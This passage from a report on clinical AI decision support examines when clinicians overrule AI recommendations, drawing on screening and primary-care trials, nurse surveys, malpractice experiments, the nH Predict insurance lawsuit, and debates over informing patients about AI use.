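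The pairs overruled the AI for 2,400 women in total, of whom 3.9 percent had cancer or developed it within about three years. Among the women recalled after arbitration, the share was 20 percent. A screening programme could reasonably decide that 3.9 percent was too low to justify a recall, but the answer is not obvious because a missed cancer is so much worse than an unnecessary recall.

Some of the 93 correct recommendations were also right for the wrong reason. For 84 of the women, experts had recorded where the cancer was:

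- In 24 cases, the AI marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20 cases, it marked the cancer and at least one other area.
- In four cases, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI correctly marked only one.
- In 36 cases, it did not mark the cancer correctly.

A reader who finds nothing suspicious in the marked area and dismisses the recommendation has judged that area correctly, even if there is a cancer elsewhere. Further tests of the marked area might not have found that cancer either.

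The readers could also compare a mammogram with earlier ones when these existed, while the AI analysed only the current images. Earlier images were available for 75 percent of the 93 cases, compared with about half of all the cases that went to arbitration with AI. These images helped the readers reject false alarms, but may also have led them to dismiss some cancers because nothing seemed to have changed since the last screening.

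Xi and Golden want research on building experts' trust and making the AI easier to understand. More trust alone would catch more of the overruled cancers, but it would also bring back many of the false alarms. Warren and colleagues mention the less drastic option of offering some women extra imaging or an earlier follow-up. That could suit the 2,400 overruled cases, since cancer was more than twice as common among them as in the whole study.

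### Results from live care

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, which reports the GEMINI study, describes a similar filter in live NHS screening. The software flagged an additional 1,345 women for extra review. Senior readers recalled 55 of them, of whom 11 had cancer. The readers dismissed over half of the flags after looking at earlier mammograms, and about 90 percent of the extra reviews took no longer than a routine reading. Letting readers overrule the AI therefore spared most of these women a recall while still finding 11 more cancers. Only longer follow-up can show how many of the 1,290 women the readers did not recall had cancer.

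The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or standard reading by two radiologists, and counted interval cancers, which appear after a screening that found nothing. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. "Noninferior" means the researchers could rule out a rate with AI that was worse than standard reading by more than a preset margin. The difference is about one woman in 5,000 and doesn't prove that AI was better. Radiologists decided whom to recall in both groups, so the trial supports using AI alongside clinicians but didn't test whether their power to overrule it helped.

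*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial about overriding, which took place in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The tool read what they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. Officers using it could follow, change or ignore its advice.

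The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. In absolute terms, the effect could have been anywhere from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one additional failure.

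The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji uses the trial to warn that doing better on measurable tasks doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes. His warning fairly applies to Emanuel and colleagues, whose evidence mostly concerns such tasks. But the trial can't refute their main claim, because it had no group in which AI worked alone.

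A panel of six family physicians reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red signal. The panel considered the tool's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 of them. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged only 284 of the 1,000 responses clinically justified.

The panel also rated the advice as unsafe or inappropriate in only 42 cases. At least 674 of the 716 unjustified responses therefore concerned advice that the panel had not faulted, so the officers' usual mistake was presumably to follow the advice too little. But the panel wasn't present, and an officer may have had a good reason that wasn't recorded, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test.

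Patients did about equally well in both groups, even though clinicians often disregarded good advice. About 98 percent of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, so most of the disregarded advice probably could not have changed the outcome within two weeks. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

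An older study by Adams and colleagues (2022) looked at hospital patients with sepsis whose alert appeared before they received antibiotics. Patients were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but they did not assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. Doctors may respond faster to typical cases or on better-staffed wards, where patients would do better anyway. Everyone in the analysis had sepsis, so the study did not measure the benefit of dismissing false alarms.

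### When an override adds value

An override can improve accuracy only when the clinician is right and the AI is wrong, so it matters whether the clinician and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a clinician and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients. The AI is wrong about 100 of them, and the clinician, working alone, is wrong about 200.

| | Their errors are unrelated | The doctor also makes all of the AI's errors |
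|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Only the AI wrong | 80 | 0 |
| Only the doctor wrong | 180 | 100 |
| Correct if the AI decides | 900 | 900 |
| Correct if the doctor always knows whom to believe | 980 | 900 |

The doctor can't improve on the AI in the right-hand column, however carefully she thinks. In the left-hand column, she could prevent most of the AI's errors even though she is less accurate than it is. They disagree about 260 patients there, and the AI is right about 180 of them. If she overrode it in a random half of the disagreements, she would correct 40 errors and cause 90, reducing the number of correct answers from 900 to 850. If she overrode it only 50 times, when she had a strong reason, and was right 40 times, the total would rise to 930.

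In breast screening, people and AI seem to make partly different mistakes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion to the London study, reports substantial but incomplete overlap between the cancers each approach found. Two human readers detected 40 cancers that one reader and the AI together missed, and 35 of them were high risk.

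A clinician is more likely to be right in a disagreement with the AI if she has information it lacks, such as the result of an earlier mammogram or the fact that Ruth's wound is clean. This advantage can shrink as the software gets more of that information. Developers could let it compare earlier mammograms, as Warren and colleagues suggest, and software that questions patients directly may collect some of what only the doctor used to hear. An override that helps patients today could therefore harm them after an update, even if the clinician's skill stays the same.

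A clinician who can overrule the AI also has to recognise which disagreements are worth acting on. The physicians who used CORA could do this to some extent. Feedback could help clinicians improve, but it can be slow. A mammogram reader who overrules the AI may not learn for three years that the woman had cancer, and will probably never find out unless the screening service passes on the diagnosis.

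## What keeps clinicians from overruling the AI?

A clinician may recognise that the software is wrong and follow it anyway. Rejecting its advice can take time she doesn't have, bring questions from her manager or expose her to a lawsuit. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a 2026 article that sets out four conditions for effective oversight. Clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A button that cancels an order meets only the last of these conditions.

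### Time and paperwork

An endocrinologist whose AI tool flags a harmless thyroid cyst has more paperwork and explaining to do if she rejects the flag than if she orders a biopsy. Suppose accepting a flag takes one minute and rejecting it takes six. If the tool wrongly flags ten nodules in a week, she will spend an hour rejecting the flags or ten minutes accepting them. Accepting them saves her 50 minutes of work but leads to ten needless biopsies, and most of that burden falls on her patients.

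Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on clinicians in this way shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. Keeping a person "in the loop" is an idea from engineering, and it appeals to hospitals because it seems to offer safety without slowing the introduction of AI. But it requires doctors who are already short of time and attention to look after patients and also reliably catch errors in complex systems whose workings they can't see. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that this makes clinician review an unreliable failsafe.

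The experiments with planted errors support doubts about the reliability of clinician review. Such review can be worth having even if it catches only some errors, but it becomes dangerous if developers test less or regulators examine less because they expect doctors to notice the mistakes. The US exemption for some decision support carries this risk.

Nurses describe similar extra work. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports on an August 2026 survey of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a commercial research firm. Fifty-seven percent said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 55 percent said they spent more time checking or correcting AI outputs. Some of that time is unavoidable if nurses are to oversee the AI. But 63 percent also said that AI had added new tasks without removing old ones, so checking presumably left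 them less time for other things.

### Authority at work

Only 38 percent of the nurses in the Black Book survey felt safe overriding AI. The sample was small, giving a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the nurses who answered may not be typical. The figure doesn't distinguish between nurses who fear punishment and nurses who fear being wrong.

Other answers suggest that punishment is at least part of it. About half the nurses (51 percent) said their employers used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching, and 56 percent said managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context. Many had changed their behaviour as a result:

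- 52 percent had changed when they documented care, or the order in which they gave it, to avoid negative flags.
- 49 percent used workarounds to reduce alerts.
- 33 percent were less willing to report a near miss.

These habits also make the software harder to evaluate. A nurse who thinks an alert is wrong but responds anyway to protect her record will appear in the log as having agreed. If she then keeps quiet about a near miss, the hospital loses another chance to learn that the tool is making mistakes.

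The strongest criticism comes from advocates. Wells and Park (2026) describe a fictional nurse, Susan, in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Susan spends a week looking for someone who can override the hospital's scheduling software and never finds anyone. During her shift, a virtual nurse interrupts her visit to one patient and sends her to another. Wells and Park based her on real nurses' experiences, and their research included focus groups. A composite can show how several problems combine in one shift but not how common they are. Scheduling software isn't decision support in the sense used here, but a nurse with too many patients has less time to question a sepsis alert.

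In 2024, National Nurses United, a US union, called for an immediate pause on AI in health care (Advisory Board, 2024). *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the union accepts that AI could help its members but wants hospitals to employ more nurses instead of using software to cover shortages. In the union's own survey, many members disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments and shift-handoff summaries. The survey doesn't establish whether the nurses were right, and in the Nairobi trial, clinicians often disregarded advice that a panel of doctors considered sound.

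Surveys by other organisations have mixed results. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* reports that only 22 percent of nurses surveyed by the website Nurse.org in 2026 trusted AI to support safe care, and 40 percent said nurses had no meaningful say in which tools their employer chose. Incredible Health, a company that helps hospitals recruit nurses, found in its *2026 State of Nursing Report* that 86 percent of nurses who used AI were satisfied with it. Nurses who dislike AI may avoid using it, which would raise that figure. The nurses in this survey also used AI mostly for administrative work, so their satisfaction does not show whether they feel able to dismiss a clinical alert.

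Asking clinicians why they overrode an alert can help a hospital catch patterns like the one in the kidney alerts, where reviewers judged most overrides inappropriate. Supervisors may share some of the nurses' concerns. Black Book Research's *Nurses Week Report* (2026), based on a survey of 118 nurse managers, found support for AI documentation tools provided that nurses keep control and don't take on more legal risk. But these managers were answering about paperwork, and they don't speak for the executives who buy the software.

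Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, puts more emphasis on involving nurses before a hospital introduces a tool. In Hagland's *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (2026), he says a hospital redesigning emergency triage should include a nurse who works there. He is also enthusiastic about sepsis models, and gives the example of a patient whose heart rate rises from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. An ordinary alarm may respond only to the last reading, while a model could connect the earlier rise with a nurse's notes and an old wound infection. If nurses help design such an alert, they may have fewer reasons to override it.

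A hospital could give nurses the kind of authority that European law will require by judging each override on the patient's circumstances and leaving the override rate out of performance reviews. But nurses would still have to worry about the courts and their licences. HIT Consultant reports that an American Nurses Association think tank wants nurses to have the final authority over care decisions. According to the report, the division of liability between nurse, hospital and developer is "dangerously ambiguous".

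### Blame for following and blame for refusing

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the care fell below an accepted professional standard and caused harm. US law usually places this liability on the physician even when AI was involved, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Hospitals may share it, depending on the facts, but software companies have limited exposure. The doctor can therefore face a claim for either kind of error:

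| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed it | Little reason for a claim | "Why didn't you use your own judgement?" |
| Doctor overrode it | "Why did you ignore the warning?" | Little reason for a claim |

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, warn that the person closest to a partly automated system can get most of the blame when the system as a whole fails. A doctor signs the order, but she may have had no say in how the developer trained the model or where the hospital set the threshold.

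Experiments with mock jurors suggest that agreeing with the AI is often the safer choice for the doctor. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes one in which US adults judged a physician choosing a dose of chemotherapy. They viewed him more favourably if he accepted the AI's advice. The effect was particularly strong when the AI recommended standard care, even if that decision turned out to be wrong and harmed the patient. Participants also supported physicians who followed harmful advice to give non-standard care.

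Rejecting correct advice seems to have the opposite effect. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) summarises an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues about a radiologist who missed an abnormality. Participants were more inclined to hold the radiologist liable if AI had found the abnormality, but less inclined if they also learned how often the AI was wrong.

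That last result gives hospitals a practical reason to record a tool's false alarms. A jury might not understand why a doctor didn't treat every flag from the first Epic sepsis model as an emergency unless it knew how often the model raised false alarms.

A follow-up experiment tested whether the order of work affects blame. According to the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a hypothetical case. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged on the scan of a patient with a suspected stroke. Doctors then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury.

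Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes the two versions. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports a difference of almost 50 percent between the two workflows.

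The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, despite reading the scan twice in one of them. The jurors apparently gave credit for forming an independent opinion first. A hospital could therefore protect its doctors in court by introducing double reading, even if diagnoses became no more accurate.

Stremitzer, one of the researchers behind the chemotherapy experiment, acknowledges that these experiments leave out much of a real lawsuit, including expert testimony. But a doctor can become cautious without ever losing a case. Suppose one in 200 nodules like the one in the endocrinologist's patient is cancer. If she overrides the AI in 200 such patients, she spares 199 of them a biopsy and delays one diagnosis. The patient with cancer may sue her for the delay, but if she orders biopsies for everyone, the 199 without cancer are unlikely to sue.

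This pressure to agree could help patients in places where clinicians ignore too much good advice, but it applies equally to a doctor who has an excellent reason to disagree.

### Making the supplier pay

Another approach is to make AI suppliers bear more of the cost. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, may fill part of the gap. It requires companies to disclose evidence and allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

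Bauer's own proposal is to use contracts to make promises of human oversight believable. A company that sells AI-written scan reports might promise that radiologists stand ready to correct them, but a hospital can't tell from the reports whether those radiologists are any good, or whether they exist. The company could agree to pay a large sum if a report is wrong, which would be expensive for a company without proper human backup.

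The hospital will be able to prove only some of the failures, so the payment has to exceed the actual loss. In Bauer's model, the promise works only if courts will enforce a multiple m of that loss, where

m ≥ 1 ÷ [θ₀ × (1 − ξκ)]

Here θ₀ is the probability that the hospital can prove a failure, before any reduction for shared mistakes. The term ξκ reduces that probability when the AI and whoever checks it rely on the same model and so tend to make the same mistakes. If θ₀ is 0.5 and ξκ is 0.2, the hospital can prove 40 percent of failures and m must be at least 2.5. For a loss of €100,000, the company would then have to promise at least €250,000 and have enough money or insurance to pay it.

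Courts are often reluctant to enforce such penalties. English courts may do so if the penalty protects a legitimate interest and isn't out of all proportion to it. Bauer points out that this is circular, because human oversight would count as a legitimate interest only if buyers could obtain it, and they can't identify the companies that provide it unless courts enforce the penalties.

Escaping this circle depends mainly on how much courts are willing to add to the actual loss. The most they will add, as a multiple of that loss, must exceed the smallest value of (m − 1) ÷ F(m), where F(m) is the share of cases in which a multiple of m would be enough. With Bauer's figures, that minimum is 1.95, so courts would have to be willing to enforce nearly three times the actual loss in total. Even then, if everyone expects courts to award only the loss itself, the market will not change and promises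 of human oversight will remain impossible to verify.

In this model, oversight suffers because penalties on companies are too weak. This doesn't show that heavier penalties on doctors would improve their oversight. The figures are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from data. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised this interest. The model covers expert services in general, so the scan-reading company is an extension of it. But the model explains why a hospital may struggle to buy real human oversight even when it is willing to pay.

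### Losing the skill to disagree

Bauer also observes that people get worse at overriding a system when the system is good, perhaps partly because they get less practice. Most of the medical evidence on this comes from colonoscopy.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using polyp-detection software in late 2021, which then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

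| Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated when it is off. If they are right, occasional AI-free days look like a weak remedy, because these doctors still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI.

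Other explanations are possible. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Detection with AI was also lower than unaided detection had been in the earlier period, although that difference was not statistically significant. Something that affected all colonoscopies, such as a change in patients or a heavier workload, could explain both declines. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

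Sánchez found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill in medicine. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) later looked for it in a Norwegian trial and didn't find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, they followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

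| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was gone. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower than at the start, but the confidence interval runs from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. A modest loss of skill is therefore possible. Some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase, and they had also gained more than a year of practice since the first, which could have hidden a loss.

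The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may reverse once doctors stop using AI. That would be more reassuring to a hospital whose software fails for a month than to one that plans to use it permanently.

Neither study measured overrides, but both are relevant because software sometimes fails to mark a polyp, and the doctor then has to find it without help. If her unaided detection has declined, she will probably miss more of the polyps that the software misses. More research is needed to find out how large that effect is and whether it occurs in other kinds of work.

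### When an insurer's software overrules the doctor

In the examples so far, the clinician treating the patient can reject the software's advice. But an insurer can also use software to question the clinician's decision, and the clinician may have no access to that software. The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, which projects how much care patients will need after they leave hospital. The US insurer UnitedHealth used it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the public insurance system for older Americans.

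The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that it used nH Predict in place of physicians' judgement and cut off care that patients still needed, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, denies this. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson says the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan.

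Both descriptions could be partly true. An employee may be allowed to depart from a projection but be under pressure not to. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites an investigation by the news outlet STAT, which reported that managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is about five hours. If the report is accurate, staff had very little room to respond to a patient who was recovering slowly.

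A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the insurer began using nH Predict and the services of its developer, naviHealth, in 2019. That is consistent with the families' account. But the insurer adopted both at once, so the algorithm's contribution can't be determined from these figures.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaced them, but allowed two to continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty to deal fairly under it. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

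On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the court granted all or part of six of the plaintiffs' seven requests. The documents include performance reviews and pay data for the care coordinators and medical directors who handled these claims. They could show whether staff who disagreed with the algorithm were penalized for it, though ArentFox Schiff notes that the material will not be public.

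The families want to represent other members as well, and the court has not yet decided whether they can. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask and said it expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The families also claim that members overpaid for insurance because they didn't get the human review they had been promised. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. The families argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that the request came too late.

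California has tried to prevent such disputes with the Physicians Make Decisions Act, or SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. The Act bars an insurer's AI from denying, delaying or changing care on the grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own circumstances. The Act probably offers little help to people in Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans.

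SB 1120 rules out denials by software alone for the patients it covers. It is less clear how well the law protects them from a reviewer who approves whatever the software suggests. The reviewer's employer may also set her targets, and unlike Ruth's doctor, she will usually decide without meeting the patient.

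## Must patients be told that AI was used?

Ruth's doctor can see the sepsis alert and decide whether to follow it, but Ruth may never learn that it exists. In most of the United States, informed consent law probably doesn't require anyone to tell her, though a few newer statutes require disclosure in particular situations. Hospitals most often ask patients about AI when the software records their conversation with the doctor, and the duty to ask then comes mainly from recording laws.

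### Two versions of the legal test

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, explains what a US patient has to prove when suing over a lack of informed consent:

- The doctor failed to disclose a specific risk that she had a duty to disclose.
- That risk came about.
- The patient, or a prudent person in the same position, would have decided differently after hearing about it.
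- No exception, such as an emergency, excused the doctor's silence.

US states are split roughly evenly between two standards for what a doctor must disclose. Under the physician-based standard, which the Kansas Supreme Court applied in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), a doctor must disclose what a reasonable practitioner would in similar circumstances. Under the patient-based standard, a doctor must disclose whatever is "material", meaning whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding whether to have the treatment. That test comes from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a case about a surgeon who had not told a young man that his back operation could paralyse him. Both tests are objective, so a doctor doesn't have to disclose something just because a particular patient would have liked to know it.

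Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures. Their consent rules would not require a doctor who prescribes antibiotics on an AI's advice to tell the patient that AI was used.

### The surgeon who doesn't mention the AI

Cohen imagines a man with prostate cancer who could have the gland removed or have doctors monitor the tumour. His physician recommends surgery and carefully explains the operation, its benefits and its risks, including incontinence. She doesn't mention that an AI system recommended surgery after analysing his age, the size of his tumour and other details in his record.

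The physician-based standard is based on what doctors already do, so it is hard to apply to a new technology that has no established custom. It also tends to work against disclosing anything new. The closest comparison is with the other things that shape a doctor's advice, such as half-remembered lectures, journal articles and her last 30 patients. Nobody expects her to list these, so Cohen thinks a duty to mention the AI is unlikely.

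The patient-based standard seems more promising, since many patients would want to know. But Cohen doubts that a court would treat a doctor's use of AI as material if it wouldn't treat the use of a journal article that way. He considers the objection that an opaque AI, whose reasoning nobody can follow, is more like astrology, which a patient would certainly want to know his doctor had used. He replies that, unlike with astrology, the doctor may have good reason to believe the AI works. Doctors prescribe approved drugs on the same basis, often without knowing the details of the trials.

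On this reasoning, a doctor would have to disclose her reliance on a tool that lacks good evidence, which could include a score that a hospital built itself and never tested properly. Cohen asks why the law wouldn't require the testing instead. A patient who learns that his doctor used an unproven tool seems to have little he can do except go elsewhere.

The man could also lose on the other parts of the test. Suppose the operation leaves him incontinent. His doctor warned him about that risk, so the harm he suffered is not one she failed to disclose. He would also have to show that a prudent patient who knew about the AI would have refused surgery, which is hard to do if the doctor would have recommended it anyway.

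Cohen also raises the case of a doctor who overrules the AI without telling the patient. If the software favoured monitoring and she recommended surgery, the patient has arguably lost more useful information than in the original example. Had he known about the conflict, he could have asked for a second opinion before an irreversible operation. But the comparison with other inputs still applies, because doctors don't usually tell patients about every article that contradicts their advice.

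### Where a legal duty is more plausible

Cohen concludes that failing to mention AI will not generally breach informed consent law. He identifies several situations in which a claim would be stronger, though still uncertain.

If a patient asks whether AI was used and the doctor falsely denies it, a court could treat this like the cases in which doctors misrepresented their credentials in answer to a patient's question. However, few patients know to ask about AI.

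Patients may also have to be told when the AI has an outsized role in the decision. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a New Jersey case from 1983, a patient agreed to surgery by one urologist, but the urologist's colleagues operated instead. The court held that a patient has a right to know who will operate. A doctor who automatically adopts whatever the software recommends has arguably let it take her place. Ruth's sepsis order would come close to this if it went through by default without anyone opening it. But the court cases mostly concern surgery, where patients more strongly expect a particular person to do the work.

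A claim is also more plausible if the hospital uses the AI to save money. In *Moore v. Regents of California*, the California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose research or economic interests that may affect their judgement. Software chosen because it leads to cheaper treatment might create that kind of conflict, unlike software used to improve a patient's care.

Cohen adds opaque systems and surgery to the list. He doubts a further comparison, with doctors who hide their inexperience, because most courts have refused to make doctors disclose it.

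### Is there a moral duty?

In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) argues that it is usually not wrong for doctors not to tell patients they used AI. This is a moral claim, and a doctor could be legally safe but still wrong to stay silent. Hatherley asks whether silence is morally objectionable, which is a stricter test than whether telling the patient would be wise. He considers four arguments for a duty to disclose and rejects all of them.

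The argument from risk is that AI brings dangers patients should be able to accept or decline. Attackers could tamper with its inputs, it may perform badly in a new hospital, and it may be biased. Hatherley replies that attackers are more likely to tamper for insurance fraud than to hurt patients, and that doctors don't warn patients about their own biases. If a system is unreliable, the hospital should test it, restrict it or stop using it, rather than ask patients to accept the danger, which moves responsibility away from the people who can reduce it.

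That last reply is strong, but it doesn't account for the many tools that are good enough to use yet less reliable for some patients, as the Epic sepsis score was for people over 69 at the Boston-area hospitals. However, telling an older patient about this weakness wouldn't correct it, though telling her doctor might.

According to the argument from rights, patients must be told about AI because they have a right to refuse its use in diagnosis and treatment planning, and they can't refuse something they don't know about. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend this right to refuse. Hatherley objects that Ploug and Holm derive it from a much broader right to act on rational concerns about the future, which would also let patients refuse any other practice that worries them on reasonable grounds.

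The materiality argument resembles the patient-based legal test. Findley and colleagues propose that information is probably material if a substantial number of patients would change their decision on hearing it. Hatherley answers that patients' preferences alone can't establish a duty to disclose. In a homophobic society many patients might reject a gay doctor, but that wouldn't oblige doctors to disclose their sexuality. He also finds no evidence that people's reluctance to rely on algorithms extends to doctors who use them, and he argues that a reasonable patient wouldn't have this reluctance, which he considers an irrational bias.

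Patients' distrust of clinical AI is sometimes rational. People who avoid a tool that outperforms the doctor are making a mistake, but a patient in Michigan in 2021 would have had good reason to distrust a sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases.

The argument from autonomy concerns values hidden in the software. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, prioritised treatments likely to maximise lifespan, but some patients care more about the quality of the time they have left. Hatherley points out that textbooks contain values too, and that the doctor can still discuss the options with the patient. He adds the condition that the doctor must know what values the system contains. Doctors may find this harder to learn in the United States, where developers of certified health records will no longer have to supply details about their predictive tools.

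Even when the doctor knows that AI was used, the patient learns very little from being told so. It would help him more to hear that the recommended drug offers a few extra months of life but has worse side effects, and to be able to say whether he wants that. The doctor could have this conversation without mentioning the software.

Another argument for disclosure appeals to trust. Hatherley quotes Ursin and colleagues, who write that not disclosing the use of AI "may amount to a form of deceit". Staying silent about a background tool is not obviously deceitful, since few patients believe that their doctor works from memory alone. But a patient who later discovers that AI was used may feel deceived, and may then hide things from the doctor. This is a good practical reason to tell patients, and it is compatible with Hatherley's argument.

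He is more worried that a hospital could use a signed disclosure form to protect itself, treating it as proof that it had done its duty even if the software was badly designed or unsuitable for the patient. Doctors already risk being blamed for systems they didn't choose, and the form could shift some of that risk to the patient.

### Is AI different from a calculator or a textbook?

Doctors have long used software without telling patients. Electrocardiogram machines have printed suggested diagnoses for years, and Cohen's impression is that few doctors mention ordinary computer decision aids. A simple formula and a machine-learning model could both estimate a patient's risk of heart disease from the same blood pressure and smoking history. It would be odd if the patient had a right to be told about the model but not the formula.

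The technique therefore seems a poor test of what to disclose. But some AI tools differ from textbooks in ways that matter to patients. A default order can start treatment without a doctor. Doctors can compare the reasoning in different textbooks, but they often can't do this with proprietary models. Some tools also send the patient's words to a company.

Telling patients can also help them correct a mistake. If Ruth knew that the alert was partly based on her pulse, she could mention that she had just struggled to reach the bathroom. To do this, she needs to know what the doctor is relying on, whether it came from AI or a nurse's chart.

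The number of tools is an argument against telling patients about each one. A hospital may run many models on every inpatient, and few patients would probably read a list of them at admission. Individual disclosure seems most worthwhile when software acts without review, largely determines a choice that depends on the patient's values, or sends identifiable conversations outside the hospital. A general notice could cover most other uses.

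### Laws that require disclosure

Laws differ on when patients must be told that AI was used. The table covers two laws from Texas, one from California and one from France. Generative AI is AI that produces text, speech or images.

| Law | Who has to tell the patient | When or how | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 (from January 2025) | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI for messages about a patient's health | In the message, with instructions for reaching a person | Doesn't apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message |
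| Texas SB 1188 (from September 2025) | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including advice on treatment based on the patient's record | Sets no particular time | Covers diagnostic purposes only |
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (from January 2026) | Providers that use an AI system in a health service or treatment | By the day the service or treatment begins | In an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible |
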